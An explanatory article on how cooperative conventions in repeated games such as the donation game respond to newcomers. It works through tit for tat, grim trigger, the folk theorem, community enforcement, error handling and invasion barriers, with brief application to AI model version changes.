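# Whether cooperative conventions survive when new agents enter a multi-agent system

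## What is a cooperative convention, and what can a new agent do to it?

A multi-agent system is a group whose members' results depend on one another's actions, such as traders in a market, animals that share food, or programs that bargain for their owners. Such groups often settle into cooperation that no contract or authority enforces. Each member helps because it expects help in return, and because it expects the others to respond if it stops. A cooperative convention is a pattern of mutually beneficial behaviour that rests on these expectations. The expectations formed among particular agents, but strangers arrive, old members leave, and the developer of an AI model can replace all its running copies with a newer version at once. Whether cooperation survives such a change depends on which agents arrive, how many there are, and what sustained the cooperation before.

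### Conventions with and without temptation

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 analysed it as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition: everyone conforms to some regularity, expects the others to conform, and prefers general conformity provided that nearly all conform already. A different regularity would have worked as well. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), which describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view, gives the example of greetings. Some groups shake hands and some bow, and either works so long as the group settles on one.

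Nobody gains by bowing to a person who holds out a hand, but an agent that takes help and gives none gains in the short term, which makes cooperation harder. Lewis's definition excludes such cases, and the economist Robert Sugden argued that it should not. He imagined two academics who exchange houses every summer, each of whom would find it easier to leave the other's house in a mess but keeps it in order because the arrangement continues. Sugden's rule for them is a version of tit for tat. Each cooperates while the other does, answers a defection by defecting for a fixed number of rounds, and accepts the same treatment without retaliating after making a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's definition could include conventions like this one with little more change than dropping its clause about preferring general conformity.

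### The donation game

The usual model of the house exchange is the donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) describes a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating has a cost c for the player and gives the other player a larger benefit b, while defecting has no cost and gives no benefit.

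Let b = 3 and c = 1. Two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 0 each, and if only one player cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. A player earns 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round two self-interested players both defect and each earn 0 instead of 2.

If the same two players meet repeatedly, with a 90% chance of another round after each one (a continuation probability δ of 0.9), they play an average of 1/(1 − δ) = 10 rounds. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* calculates a strategy's expected total payoff by weighting the payoff in each round by the probability that the game reaches that round. The total is π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + …, where π₀ is the payoff in the first round.

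Repetition lets a player make its behaviour depend on what the other has done. Four strategies are enough to show most of what can happen:

- *Always cooperate* gives in every round, whatever it receives.
- *Always defect* never gives.
- *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move.
- *Grim trigger* cooperates until either player has defected once, and then defects for ever.

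The table gives the expected total of the strategy on the left when it plays the strategy at the top.

| | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| **Tit for tat** | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| **Always defect** | 30 | 3 | 0 |

Two cooperating players each earn 2 a round, or 20 over ten rounds. Against tit for tat, a defector gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because tit for tat loses 1 in that round and then stops giving. Against an unconditional cooperator, the defector gains 3 every round and the cooperator loses 1, for totals of 30 and −10. Grim trigger has no separate row because it earns exactly what tit for tat earns against these three opponents. The two strategies differ only when a partner defects and then returns to cooperation, since tit for tat cooperates with that partner again after one round and grim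 trigger never does.

### Equilibrium, and what lies off the path

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can earn more by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. With these numbers, two players of tit for tat are in equilibrium. A player that defected in the first round could get at most 18.3, which is less than the 20 it would get by always cooperating. To get 18.3, it would have to return to cooperation straight away, gaining 3 in the first round, losing 1 in the second while the other retaliated, and then earning 2 a round again. Two unconditional cooperators are not in equilibrium, because either could raise its total from 20 to 30 by switching to defection. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, because cooperating with a partner who never gives is always a loss. The same game therefore has one equilibrium worth 20 to each player and another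 worth nothing.

If everyone in a population plays tit for tat, every move is cooperation. The same is true if everyone plays grim trigger or cooperates unconditionally, or if the population mixes the three strategies, so even a complete record of play could not distinguish these populations. The strategies prescribe the same moves on-path, in situations that arise when everyone follows the convention, but different moves off-path, in situations that arise only after someone has departed from it. As the table shows, a defector can earn 3 or 30 from a partner, depending on an off-path instruction that the partner may never have carried out.

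### How a strategy gains ground

Nash equilibrium concerns a change of strategy by one player. To follow a whole population, theorists add a rule by which strategies that earn more become more common. Under the rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats as the usual one, a strategy's next share equals its present share multiplied by its own score and divided by the population's average score. Suppose that 90% of a large population plays tit for tat, 10% always defects, and everyone is equally likely to meet anyone. Tit for tat then averages 17.9 and defection 2.7, so the defectors' share drops to under 2% after one step. If unconditional cooperators replace the tit for tat players, defectors average 27 and cooperators 17, so the defectors' share rises from 10% to 15%.

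Biologists read the rule as natural selection, in which higher scorers leave more offspring. Social scientists more often read it as imitation. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023), for instance, a learner compares its own payoff with a role model's. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) leaves open which reading applies, since its mathematics fits both.

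Redeployment is a third route for AI agents. An operator who sees one version earn more than another can run more copies of it, without any agent inheriting or imitating anything. The analogy with selection is loose, because operators also retire models that cost too much to run or that a supplier has withdrawn. Another version can then gain share without having earned more in its dealings with other agents.

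### Four kinds of newcomer

Residents are agents already in the population that follow the convention. A newcomer is an agent that enters the population, called a mutant in evolutionary models.

People usually imagine the newcomer as a defector. Among players of tit for tat, a defector gains 3 from each partner, and each partner ends with −1 instead of the 20 it would have earned with another resident. Of that loss of 21, only 1 comes from being exploited, and the other 20 is the benefit of cooperation that never happens. But the first round is enough to identify a defector.

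A newcomer may also mean well but follow a different convention. Suppose it comes from a group whose members take turns, so it gives in odd rounds and expects to receive in even ones. A resident playing tit for tat treats the newcomer's first pause as a defection, withholds in the next round, and resumes after the newcomer gives again. From the second round on, the two take turns, though neither has adopted the other's rule. The newcomer ends with about 12 and the resident with about 10, whereas two residents would have had 20 each. A resident playing grim trigger would have stopped giving for good after the first pause. Turn-taking is a poor convention in this game because a pair that alternates earns half as much as a pair that cooperates in every round. In games with other payoffs, as LaPorte and colleagues note, taking turns is better, and there the newcomer's habit would be worth learning.

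An unconditional cooperator does no harm when it arrives among players of tit for tat. Everyone cooperates on every move, and the newcomer and the residents each earn 20. The newcomer is neutral because it differs from the residents only off-path. It would keep cooperating with a defector, but this difference doesn't show until a defector arrives. García and Traulsen describe the corresponding weakness in a model where cooperators give up some of their own payoff to punish free riders. In their model, cooperators who do not punish can drift in among those who do, and defectors can then invade the cooperators.

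Finally, a new agent may intend to comply but make a mistake. Game theorists call such mistakes "trembling hands", and *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) notes that tit for tat and grim trigger both perform well in an ideal world without them. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident in the first round, the other copies the defection, the first copies that, and the pair trades defections until the game ends, with totals of about 11 and 9. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* calls such episodes long and costly vendettas. Between two grim triggers, the same mistake ends cooperation at once and leaves them with 3 and −1, exactly as if one of them had been a committed defector. Under Sugden's rule, the player at fault accepts one round of punishment, and the totals are much higher, at 18.3 and 17.9. The damage from an honest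 mistake therefore depends mostly on the response that the residents' convention prescribes.

### One at a time, in a trickle, or all at once

A newcomer that enters alone meets almost only residents, so its success depends on how well it does against them. Much of the theory starts from this case. García and Traulsen, for example, work mainly in the limit where a single mutant appears in a population that has settled on one strategy, and either takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears.

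New agents may instead keep arriving. In simulations described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund added a small amount of a randomly chosen strategy every 100 generations. Each arrival may have little effect on its own, but the effects can add up, and a neutral newcomer may still be present when a defector arrives.

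The outcome also depends on which strategies mutation can introduce. García and Traulsen compared two assumptions for a set of eight strategies, each made up of three instructions: what to do first, what to do after the other cooperates, and what to do after the other defects. When a mutation could produce any of the eight, tit for tat was the most common strategy over a wide range of conditions. When a mutation could alter only one instruction, that range shrank sharply. Tit for tat and always cooperate differ by only one instruction. If a new AI model is more often a modification of its predecessor than a fresh draw from all possible strategies, the second assumption may fit AI models better, though nobody designed the eight-strategy set with them in mind.

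In a version change, a newer model replaces some or all copies of an older one, so a large share of the population changes at once and in the same way. The newcomers then meet one another often, so a strategy that would fail for a single newcomer can succeed. In a population that always defects, a lone tit-for-tat player earns −1 from every partner, and its strategy does not spread. If tit-for-tat players replace a tenth of the population, they average 1.1 against the defectors' 0.3, because the 20 they earn with one another outweighs their small losses to defectors. A large entry can therefore establish cooperation, but a large entry of some other strategy could drive it out just as quickly, even where the residents would have resisted a single newcomer.

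### What it means for a convention to survive

In the strictest sense, a convention survives if it resists newcomers, meaning that they earn less than residents and dwindle while cooperation hardly falls. Evolutionary stability, the property of repelling any sufficiently small group of mutants, is a formal version of this.

A convention may also give way and recover. In one series of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, most runs ended in universal defection. But when a run included a strategy very close to tit for tat, defectors spread until they ran out of players to exploit, and then the few remaining reciprocators multiplied and displaced them. An observer who checked only halfway through such a run would have concluded that cooperation had collapsed.

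Generous tit for tat, a more forgiving variant that sometimes cooperates even after a defection, then replaced the strategy that brought about this recovery. Cooperation survived, but under a different convention. For most purposes that counts as success, just as a town loses nothing when its people switch from bowing to shaking hands, provided they all switch together.

Average payoff is the easiest thing to measure. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) explains that in the donation game, the average payoff per round, as a fraction of b − c, equals the frequency of cooperation. But a population of tit for tat and a population of unconditional cooperators both score 100%, even though a few defectors would ruin only the unconditional cooperators. A test of whether a convention survives therefore has to include some departures from it. Otherwise,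 the test will not detect the loss of the responses that protect the convention.

A cooperative convention's survival may also be bad for people outside it, whom the donation game leaves out because it has only two players. For example, sellers follow a cooperative convention when they keep prices high because each expects a price war if it undercuts the others. If a newcomer breaks this convention and others copy it, the sellers end up worse off and their customers better off.

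## How does punishment that is never carried out sustain cooperation?

The sellers' expectation of a price war can keep prices high for years, even if the war never breaks out. In the donation game, we can calculate exactly how such an expectation works, how severe the expected response has to be, and what happens when somebody triggers it by mistake.

### The grim-trigger condition

Suppose that two players both follow grim trigger. If neither defects, each earns b − c in every round, for an expected total of

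(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

A player that defects now collects b, because its partner is still cooperating. From the next round on the partner always defects, and the best reply is to defect as well, for 0. The defector's total is therefore b, and cooperation pays as long as

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. At that value the game lasts 1.5 rounds on average, so a cooperator expects 2 × 1.5 = 3, the same as a defector gets in the first round. At δ = 0.9, a cooperator expects 20 and a defector still gets 3. Waiting until a later round to defect doesn't help, because with a constant δ the choice is the same in every round.

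*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a sharp threshold at a discount factor of one half. Below that threshold, the only equilibrium is defection in every round, but at one half many others appear, including full cooperation backed by grim trigger.

The 3 in the comparison between 20 and 3 is the payoff in a game that the two players avoid by cooperating, so neither ever receives it. As long as nobody makes a mistake, whether the threatened punishment would last one round or forever makes no difference to their payoffs, because it is never carried out. But the threat works only on a player that expects it. A newcomer that mistook its grim-trigger partner for an unconditional cooperator would compare 20 with 30 and defect.

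### Threats that a player would want to carry out

A Nash equilibrium can rely on threats that nobody would have reason to carry out, because its definition does not require that a player would still want to follow its own strategy after somebody had defected. Subgame perfection, a stricter standard that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965, requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including those it never reaches.

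Grim trigger meets this standard. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever, so defecting is the best reply. Tit for tat generally fails it. Suppose player A defected in the last round while player B cooperated. Under tit for tat, B should now defect and A, copying B's last move, should cooperate. If B defects, the two take turns defecting, and B receives 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, for a total of about 11. If B cooperates instead, both are cooperating again and B expects 20. B would therefore rather not retaliate, and if A knew this, A could defect without being punished.

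Different payoffs wouldn't solve the problem, because B gets the same alternating sequence by retaliating as A gets by defecting once and then returning to tit for tat. A is deterred only if that sequence is worth no more than steady cooperation, but B is willing to retaliate only if it is worth at least as much. Both conditions hold only if the two are worth the same, which in the donation game happens only at δ = c/b. A fixed program would retaliate anyway, but a player that reconsiders its options would stop, and so might a program whose operator retrains it on its own results.

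The remedy is to make the response to a defection part of the convention, so that departing from that response also has consequences. In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) does this with simple penal codes, which specify one path of play for normal times and one punishment path for each player. A player that departs from the current path, whether that path is cooperation or somebody's punishment, triggers its own punishment path from the beginning. Players are therefore punished for failing to punish others, and a player that resists its own punishment has to start it again. Abreu proved that these codes can produce any outcome that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce, even though each player's punishment is the same for every offence.

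Sugden's rule for the two academics, with a restart added, is a penal code for the donation game. After a defection, the offender must cooperate for one round while its partner defects, and then both cooperate again. With δ = 0.9, accepting the punishment is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17 to the offender. Refusing yields 0 in the current round and the same punishment in the next, which is worth 0.9 × 17 = 15.3. The partner earns 21 by punishing and would earn 20 by skipping the punishment. The initial defection is worth 18.3, compared with 20 for cooperating. A defector saves c at once and loses b in the next round, so the rule deters defection whenever δb is at least c. Grim trigger has the same threshold, δ = one third, so in this game a permanent punishment deters no wider range of players than one round that the offender accepts.

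Punishing is easy here because a punisher who defects avoids the loss that comes with cooperating. In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the punisher loses 2 in every round of the punishment, more than the offender does. Under an earlier method, which they trace to Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein, a player who refuses to punish faces a second punishment, a player who refuses to carry out the second faces a third, and so on. Each punishment has to be harsher than the last, but when players care less about later rounds, making a punishment longer eventually stops making it harsher. In Fudenberg and Maskin's method, both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds after either one deviates, then return to normal play. If either deviates during the punishment, the count starts again.

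### What the folk theorem leaves open

With this construction, Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version of the folk theorem. They showed that in any two-player game, if the players are patient enough, every combination of payoffs that is feasible and individually rational can be produced by a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Payoffs are feasible if some pattern of play produces them on average, and individually rational if each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. These two conditions are obviously necessary, as Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) point out in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, but it is surprising that so little else is needed.

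For games with three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin add a condition on the payoffs that makes it possible to reward those who carried out a punishment without also rewarding the offender. They show why the condition is needed with a game in which three players always receive identical payoffs. No subgame-perfect equilibrium of that game gives each player a payoff below one quarter, although in principle two players could hold the third to zero.

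In the donation game, a player can always secure 0 by defecting. Permanent defection is an equilibrium, and any feasible arrangement that leaves both players above 0 can be one too. Full cooperation gives each player 2 per round, and taking turns gives each an average of 1. The arrangement can also be unequal. If A gives in every round and B only in every second round, A averages 0.5 and B 2.5. A would do better under almost any other convention, but if B would never give again after a refusal, A's best reply is to keep giving.

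In their synthesis of these theorems, Benoît and Krishna (1996) describe the set of equilibrium outcomes as typically "essentially unrestricted". A newcomer therefore cannot work out which convention the residents follow just from knowing the payoffs and that the residents are patient and self-interested. A record of unbroken cooperation also doesn't show how they would respond to a defection.

The theorem also assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both players know, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation can be restored in a long finite game if there is a small probability that a player is "crazy", meaning committed to a particular rule. But the outcome then depends on which rule the crazy player might follow, and by varying that rule, Fudenberg and Maskin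 could again support any individually rational outcome in a two-player game.

### Punishment among strangers

So far the same two players have met in every round. In a larger community, a defector may never meet its victim again, and its next partner may not know what happened. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only its own experience. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) describes the strategy. Everyone starts by cooperating. Once a player or its partner defects, that player defects against every later partner. Those partners then do the same, so the punishment spreads until it reaches the original defector.

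Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, describe how defection spreads. The number of defectors never falls and at most doubles each round, and a single defection leads everyone to defect within a finite time. Suppose 100 agents play the donation game with δ = 0.9 and change partners at random each round. If the number of defectors grows at its average rate, there are 2 in the second round, 4 in the third, about 28 in the sixth and 74 in the eighth, and nearly everyone defects by the tenth. The first defector gets about 14 in total before it runs out of cooperators to exploit. That is much more than the 3 it would get from a fixed partner, but less than the 20 it would get from continued cooperation, so the threat deters defection. In a community of 10,000, defection takes longer to spread back to the first defector, which would get about 22. Defecting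 would then be better than cooperating, and only more patient agents would cooperate.

If the threat fails to deter a single defection in the first round, the average member's total in the community of 100 falls from 20 to about 9.5. With fixed partners, that defection would have harmed only one pair. The defector's motive makes little difference. If a newcomer defects once because it doesn't know the convention, then cooperates from then on, its victim still spreads defection through the community, only about one round later. The average member then ends with about 10.5.

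The punishment also has a credibility problem. An agent that meets a defector in the first round knows that defection has barely begun to spread, and may prefer to keep cooperating to slow it down. Pei explains that Kandori's strategy overcomes this problem if an agent loses enough by cooperating with a defector, but the loss required becomes implausibly large as the community grows.

In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), Glenn Ellison dealt with both difficulties by making the punishment milder. In the version that Pei presents, everyone observes the same random number after each round, and if it is high enough, they all return to cooperation together. The chance of this amnesty has to be low enough to deter defection, but high enough that an agent that has seen a defection would rather punish than contain the infection. Ellison showed that if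 players are patient enough, some probability satisfies both conditions. This is because one more infected agent makes less difference when others are already infected, so an agent that is only just willing to cooperate while nobody is infected will prefer to defect once somebody is.

For the community of 100 with δ = 0.9, the chance of amnesty can be about 7% a round before defecting becomes the better choice. At that rate, the average member ends with about 16 after one defection, instead of 9.5 without amnesty. Ellison also found a way to do without the shared random number. The players treat the rounds as, say, ten interleaved games, each played every tenth round, so a defection spreads only within its own game. But if errors continue, cooperation in this version still eventually breaks down.

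Cooperation recovers more easily from mistakes than from the presence of agents that always defect. Pei distinguishes trembles that strike each player independently in each round from a small chance that a given player is committed to defection. After an amnesty, nearly all players who have only made mistakes will cooperate again. If some members always defect, an agent that has met several of them may conclude that there are many and see no reason to resume cooperating. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) studies communities in which agents see a few of a partner's past actions. It finds that adding a few committed agents, however they behave, makes defection the only equilibrium outcome when defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. When defecting gains more against a defector, essentially only one combination of strategies can still support cooperation. The donation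 game lies on the boundary, because defecting saves c in either case.

When partnerships often fail by accident, even the best forgiving version of contagion loses much of the gains from cooperation. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) model a community where cooperation between two partners fails with some probability and each agent sees its partner's record. After a failure, a cooperator becomes a permanent defector with a probability that the convention can set as low as deterrence allows. Under their formula, a community playing the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 can keep at most 88% of the gains from cooperation if 5% of cooperative meetings fail, and at most 69% if 10% fail. If more than one in nine fail, it can keep nothing. Accidents do less damage in fixed partnerships, because their effects cannot spread to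 agents outside the partnership.

Newcomers sustain cooperation in this model. Agents leave at a constant rate and others replace them. Since defectors never reform, the only new cooperators are arrivals with clean records.

A community with specialised enforcers may not need contagion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2015), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, find that when enforcers are effective enough, the best arrangement is for them to punish each offence once and for ordinary members not to punish.

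### Errors and the trembling hand

Without errors, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation produce the same payoffs against each other, so payoffs don't favour either. In 1975 Selten proposed a test that separates such strategies. The test assumes that players sometimes make moves they didn't intend, as if their hands trembled, and that every possible move has at least a tiny probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if its strategies remain best replies to some pattern of these mistakes as the mistakes become ever rarer. Situations that would never arise without mistakes now have some chance of arising, so a player's plan for them affects its expected payoff.

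Evolutionary models usually use trembles without the full definition. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010), for example, makes the rare-error assumption that two players err independently, each with a small probability ε in any round. These occasional errors also affect drift, because they give punishing strategies a chance to earn more than strategies that never punish.

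Even very rare errors expose tit for tat's credibility problem. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) works out best replies among strategies that choose a definite move based on both players' previous moves. With an arbitrarily small error rate, the best reply to tit for tat is to always cooperate, because this ends the cycle of retaliation that a mistake starts. The best reply to unconditional cooperation, however, is to always defect.

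### One mistake, round by round

How many points players lose after a mistake depends on the strategy they both follow. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result (2 or 3 points) and switches after a bad one (0 or −1). Generous tit for tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it still cooperates after a defection with a probability that is usually set to 1 − c/b, which is two thirds here.

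In the table, both players follow the same strategy, and one of them defects by mistake in round 1. The move of the player who erred is listed first, with C for cooperation and D for defection. The totals assume δ = 0.9 and no further mistakes. The last column shows what a committed defector would earn against the strategy.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Erring player's total | Partner's total | Committed defector's total |
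|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| **Tit for tat** | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | 11.1 | 8.9 | 3 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 19.2 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| **Generous tit for tat** | D, C | C, C (2 in 3) | C, C (8 in 9) | C, C (26 in 27) | 20.1 | 17.0 | 21 |

Neither grim trigger nor tit for tat recovers by itself.

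Win-stay lose-shift recovers through a round of mutual defection. The erring player earned 3, so it defects again, while its partner earned −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0, both switch, and cooperation resumes in round 3. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, win-stay lose-shift is evolutionarily stable when players move simultaneously, if errors are rare enough and the benefit is large enough relative to the cost. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that when players move in turn, neither tit for tat nor win-stay lose-shift can return to cooperation after an unintended defection.

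Generous tit for tat recovers from an accidental defection by chance, because the partner overlooks it two times in three. If the partner retaliates instead, the player who made the mistake has the same chance of overlooking the retaliation, and so on, so a long run of retaliation is very unlikely.

### Why tit for tat cooperates only half the time

When games average ten rounds and the error rate is 1%, most pairs playing tit for tat never make a mistake. In a very long game, mistakes are certain, and the pair moves between both cooperating, both defecting, and taking turns defecting.

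While both players cooperate or both defect, a mistake by either one starts the alternation, so the chance of leaving either pattern is about 2ε per round. The alternation changes to mutual cooperation if the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, and to mutual defection if the player due to cooperate defects by mistake. Each of these changes has a chance of about ε per round.

In the long run, switches into each pattern must balance switches out of it. The pair therefore spends half its time alternating, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. Players cooperate in every move during mutual cooperation and in half their moves during alternation, so they cooperate in ¼ + ½ × ½ = ½ of all moves. Each player earns an average of 1 per round instead of 2.

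The error rate cancels out because it affects every transition in the same proportion. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% makes a spell of mutual cooperation last about 500 rounds instead of 50, but it also makes the other spells ten times longer. Rarer errors help only if the game is likely to end before many of them happen.

### Severe or forgiving

In the last column of the table, grim trigger and tit for tat hold a committed defector to 3, while generous tit for tat, which sometimes forgives, lets it earn 21, more than the 20 it would earn by cooperating. The usual forgiveness probability, two thirds here, is the highest that still deters defection in an endless game, where a defector receives b from two thirds of its partner's moves, or 2 a round, the same as a cooperator. If the game may end after any round, part of the punishment never arrives, so the limit falls to 1 − c/(δb), or about 63%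 when δ = 0.9. Two thirds is above that limit, which is why the erring player in the table gains slightly from its own mistake. If a resident population sets its forgiveness at two thirds and then becomes a little less likely to meet the same partners again, newcomers have a reason to defect.

Some forgiving rules are also predictable enough to exploit. Tit for two tats, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* lists as a modification of tit for tat, defects only after two defections in a row. It ignores a single mistake, but a partner that defects every second round never triggers retaliation and averages 2.5 a round.

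Rules that keep track of who is at fault avoid much of this trade-off. Under Sugden's rule with a restart, a mistake leaves the players with payoffs of 18.3 and 17.9, while a committed defector gets only 3 because it never serves its punishment. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes a strategy with similar properties that remembers the last two rounds. It normally plays tit for tat, but after defecting by mistake it does the opposite of what its partner last did until both are cooperating again. Two players using this strategy return to cooperation in the third round after the mistake, without exposing themselves to exploitation.

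These repairs require both players to agree about what happened. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016), for instance, assumes that players may make the wrong move but never misread the payoffs they receive. The players also have to share the rule. Suppose a newcomer that plays ordinary tit for tat defects once by mistake against a resident that follows Sugden's rule. The resident defects in the next round, as the rule allows, and then goes back to cooperating. But the newcomer copies that defection, and the resident punishes it as a new offence. The two keep alternating and end with about 11 and 9, the same as two players of tit for tat. The resident's rule would have restored cooperation within two rounds if the newcomer had shared it.

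## Can a few newcomers displace a cooperative convention?

A population that plays tit for tat can easily repel a few defectors, but it has no defence against a few unconditional cooperators, because they earn exactly what the residents earn. If enough unconditional cooperators accumulate, defectors can enter.

### Evolutionary stability and the invasion barrier

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price defined what it takes for a population to resist any rare mutant. Write E(S, T) for the total that strategy S earns against strategy T. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if every other strategy T meets one of two conditions:

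- Residents earn more against one another than T earns against them: E(S, S) > E(T, S).
- T does equally well against residents, so that E(T, S) = E(S, S), but residents earn more against T than T earns against its own kind: E(S, T) > E(T, T).

Payoffs against residents are compared first because a rare mutant meets hardly anyone else. If mutants and residents do equally well against residents, any difference in their payoffs comes from the few meetings with mutants. Neutral stability also allows the two sides of the last inequality to be equal, so it rules out mutants that earn more than the residents but not those that earn the same.

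To see how rare a mutant has to be, suppose that a share y of the population plays T. Residents then average (1 − y)E(S, S) + yE(S, T), and mutants average (1 − y)E(T, S) + yE(T, T). If each strategy does better than the other against its own kind, the two averages are equal at

y* = [E(S, S) − E(T, S)] / [E(S, S) − E(T, S) + E(T, T) − E(S, T)].

The invasion barrier is the share of mutants below which they earn less than the residents and dwindle, and above which they earn more and spread. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the same threshold from the residents' share instead of the mutants'.

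With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, players of tit for tat earn an average of 20 − 21y when a share y of the population always defects, and the defectors earn an average of 3 − 3y. These averages are equal at y = 17/18, or about 94%, so in a population of 100, defectors earn more only if there are at least 95 of them. In general, the break-even share is (δb − c)/(δ(b − c)). It is zero when δ = c/b, below which tit for tat no longer deters defection, and it approaches 100% as the game gets longer.

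### How unconditional cooperators drift in

If the newcomers always cooperate, all four payoffs are 20, so the formula for the barrier gives zero divided by zero. Selection doesn't act on the newcomers' share, which changes only by chance. In one of the imitation processes that Traulsen and Hauert describe, a learner compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model, and if they are equal, it picks between the two strategies at random. Each such event is as likely to add an unconditional cooperator as to remove one.

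Most neutral newcomers soon disappear, but in a population of N agents, the descendants or imitators of a single neutral newcomer take over completely with probability 1/N. The chance that they ever number k is 1/k, so in a population of 100, about one such group in 63 grows to 63 agents.

A larger population gives less protection than these figures suggest. If each agent has the same small chance of producing a neutral mutant, a population ten times larger produces ten times as many, but each is a tenth as likely to take over, so neutral takeovers begin just as often.

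As the share of unconditional cooperators drifts upwards, everyone still cooperates and earns 20, but a defector would earn more and more. If a share x of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest plays tit for tat, a single defector earns 30x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + 27x. That is 3 when everyone plays tit for tat, 16.5 when half the population cooperates unconditionally, and more than 20 once x passes 17/27, or about 63%.

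The general formula for this drift threshold is 1 − c/(δb), which is also the highest rate of forgiveness that deters defection. The two are equal because a defector earns as much from a population in which 63% never retaliate as from a partner that forgives 63% of defections. Longer games raise the threshold only slightly, because it always stays below 1 − c/b, which is two thirds here. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the drift threshold only from 63% to 66%, while the barrier against defectors rises from 94% to 99.5%.

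### When the defectors arrive

In *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) use tit for tat, unconditional cooperation and defection to illustrate what they call an indirect invasion. Defectors cannot invade a population of tit for tat players on their own, but they can after unconditional cooperation, a neutral mutant, has become common.

Cooperation can still survive past 63%, however. Once defectors are present, tit for tat earns more than unconditional cooperation, because a player of tit for tat loses 1 against a defector and an unconditional cooperator loses 10. Let z be the share playing tit for tat and y the share that defects. Tit for tat then earns 20 − 21y, while the population averages 20(1 − y) − 18zy. The difference is y(18z − 1), so tit for tat gains ground whenever there are any defectors and more than 1/18 of the population plays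 tit for tat, regardless of how the rest of the population divides.

The table shows how a large population changes after a very small number of defectors arrive. It uses the replicator equation, the continuous version of the rule that higher-scoring strategies gain share.

| Unconditional cooperators at the start | Largest share that defectors reach | Where the population ends |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | They decline at once | Full cooperation, about 50% unconditional |
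| 70% | 4% | Full cooperation, 54% unconditional |
| 80% | 30% | Full cooperation, 31% unconditional |
| 90% | 79% | Full cooperation, 1% unconditional |
| 95% | 100% | Universal defection |

When unconditional cooperators start at between 63% and 94% of the population, the defectors spread by exploiting them and then lose to the remaining players of tit for tat. This leaves the population better defended than before, but payoffs can drop sharply along the way. If unconditional cooperators start at 90%, the average payoff falls from 20 to about 2 at the height of the defection. A small population may not recover at all, since the last few players of tit for tat can disappear by chance. Recovery also takes more players of tit for tat when games are shorter. With δ = 3/4, the value in García and van Veelen's example, they must make up more than a sixth of the population instead of an eighteenth.

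### No strategy is safe from every sequence of newcomers

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that no strategy with a definite instruction for every situation, including tit for tat, is evolutionarily stable. Two copies of such a strategy produce only one sequence of moves, so they never reach some situations. A mutant that differs only in what it would do in one of these situations plays exactly as a resident would, against both residents and other mutants. The mutant is therefore neutral. All the payoffs are equal, so the resident strategy fails both of Maynard Smith and Price's conditions. Even permanent defection has this problem, because defectors never receive help from each other, so how they would respond to it doesn't affect their payoffs.

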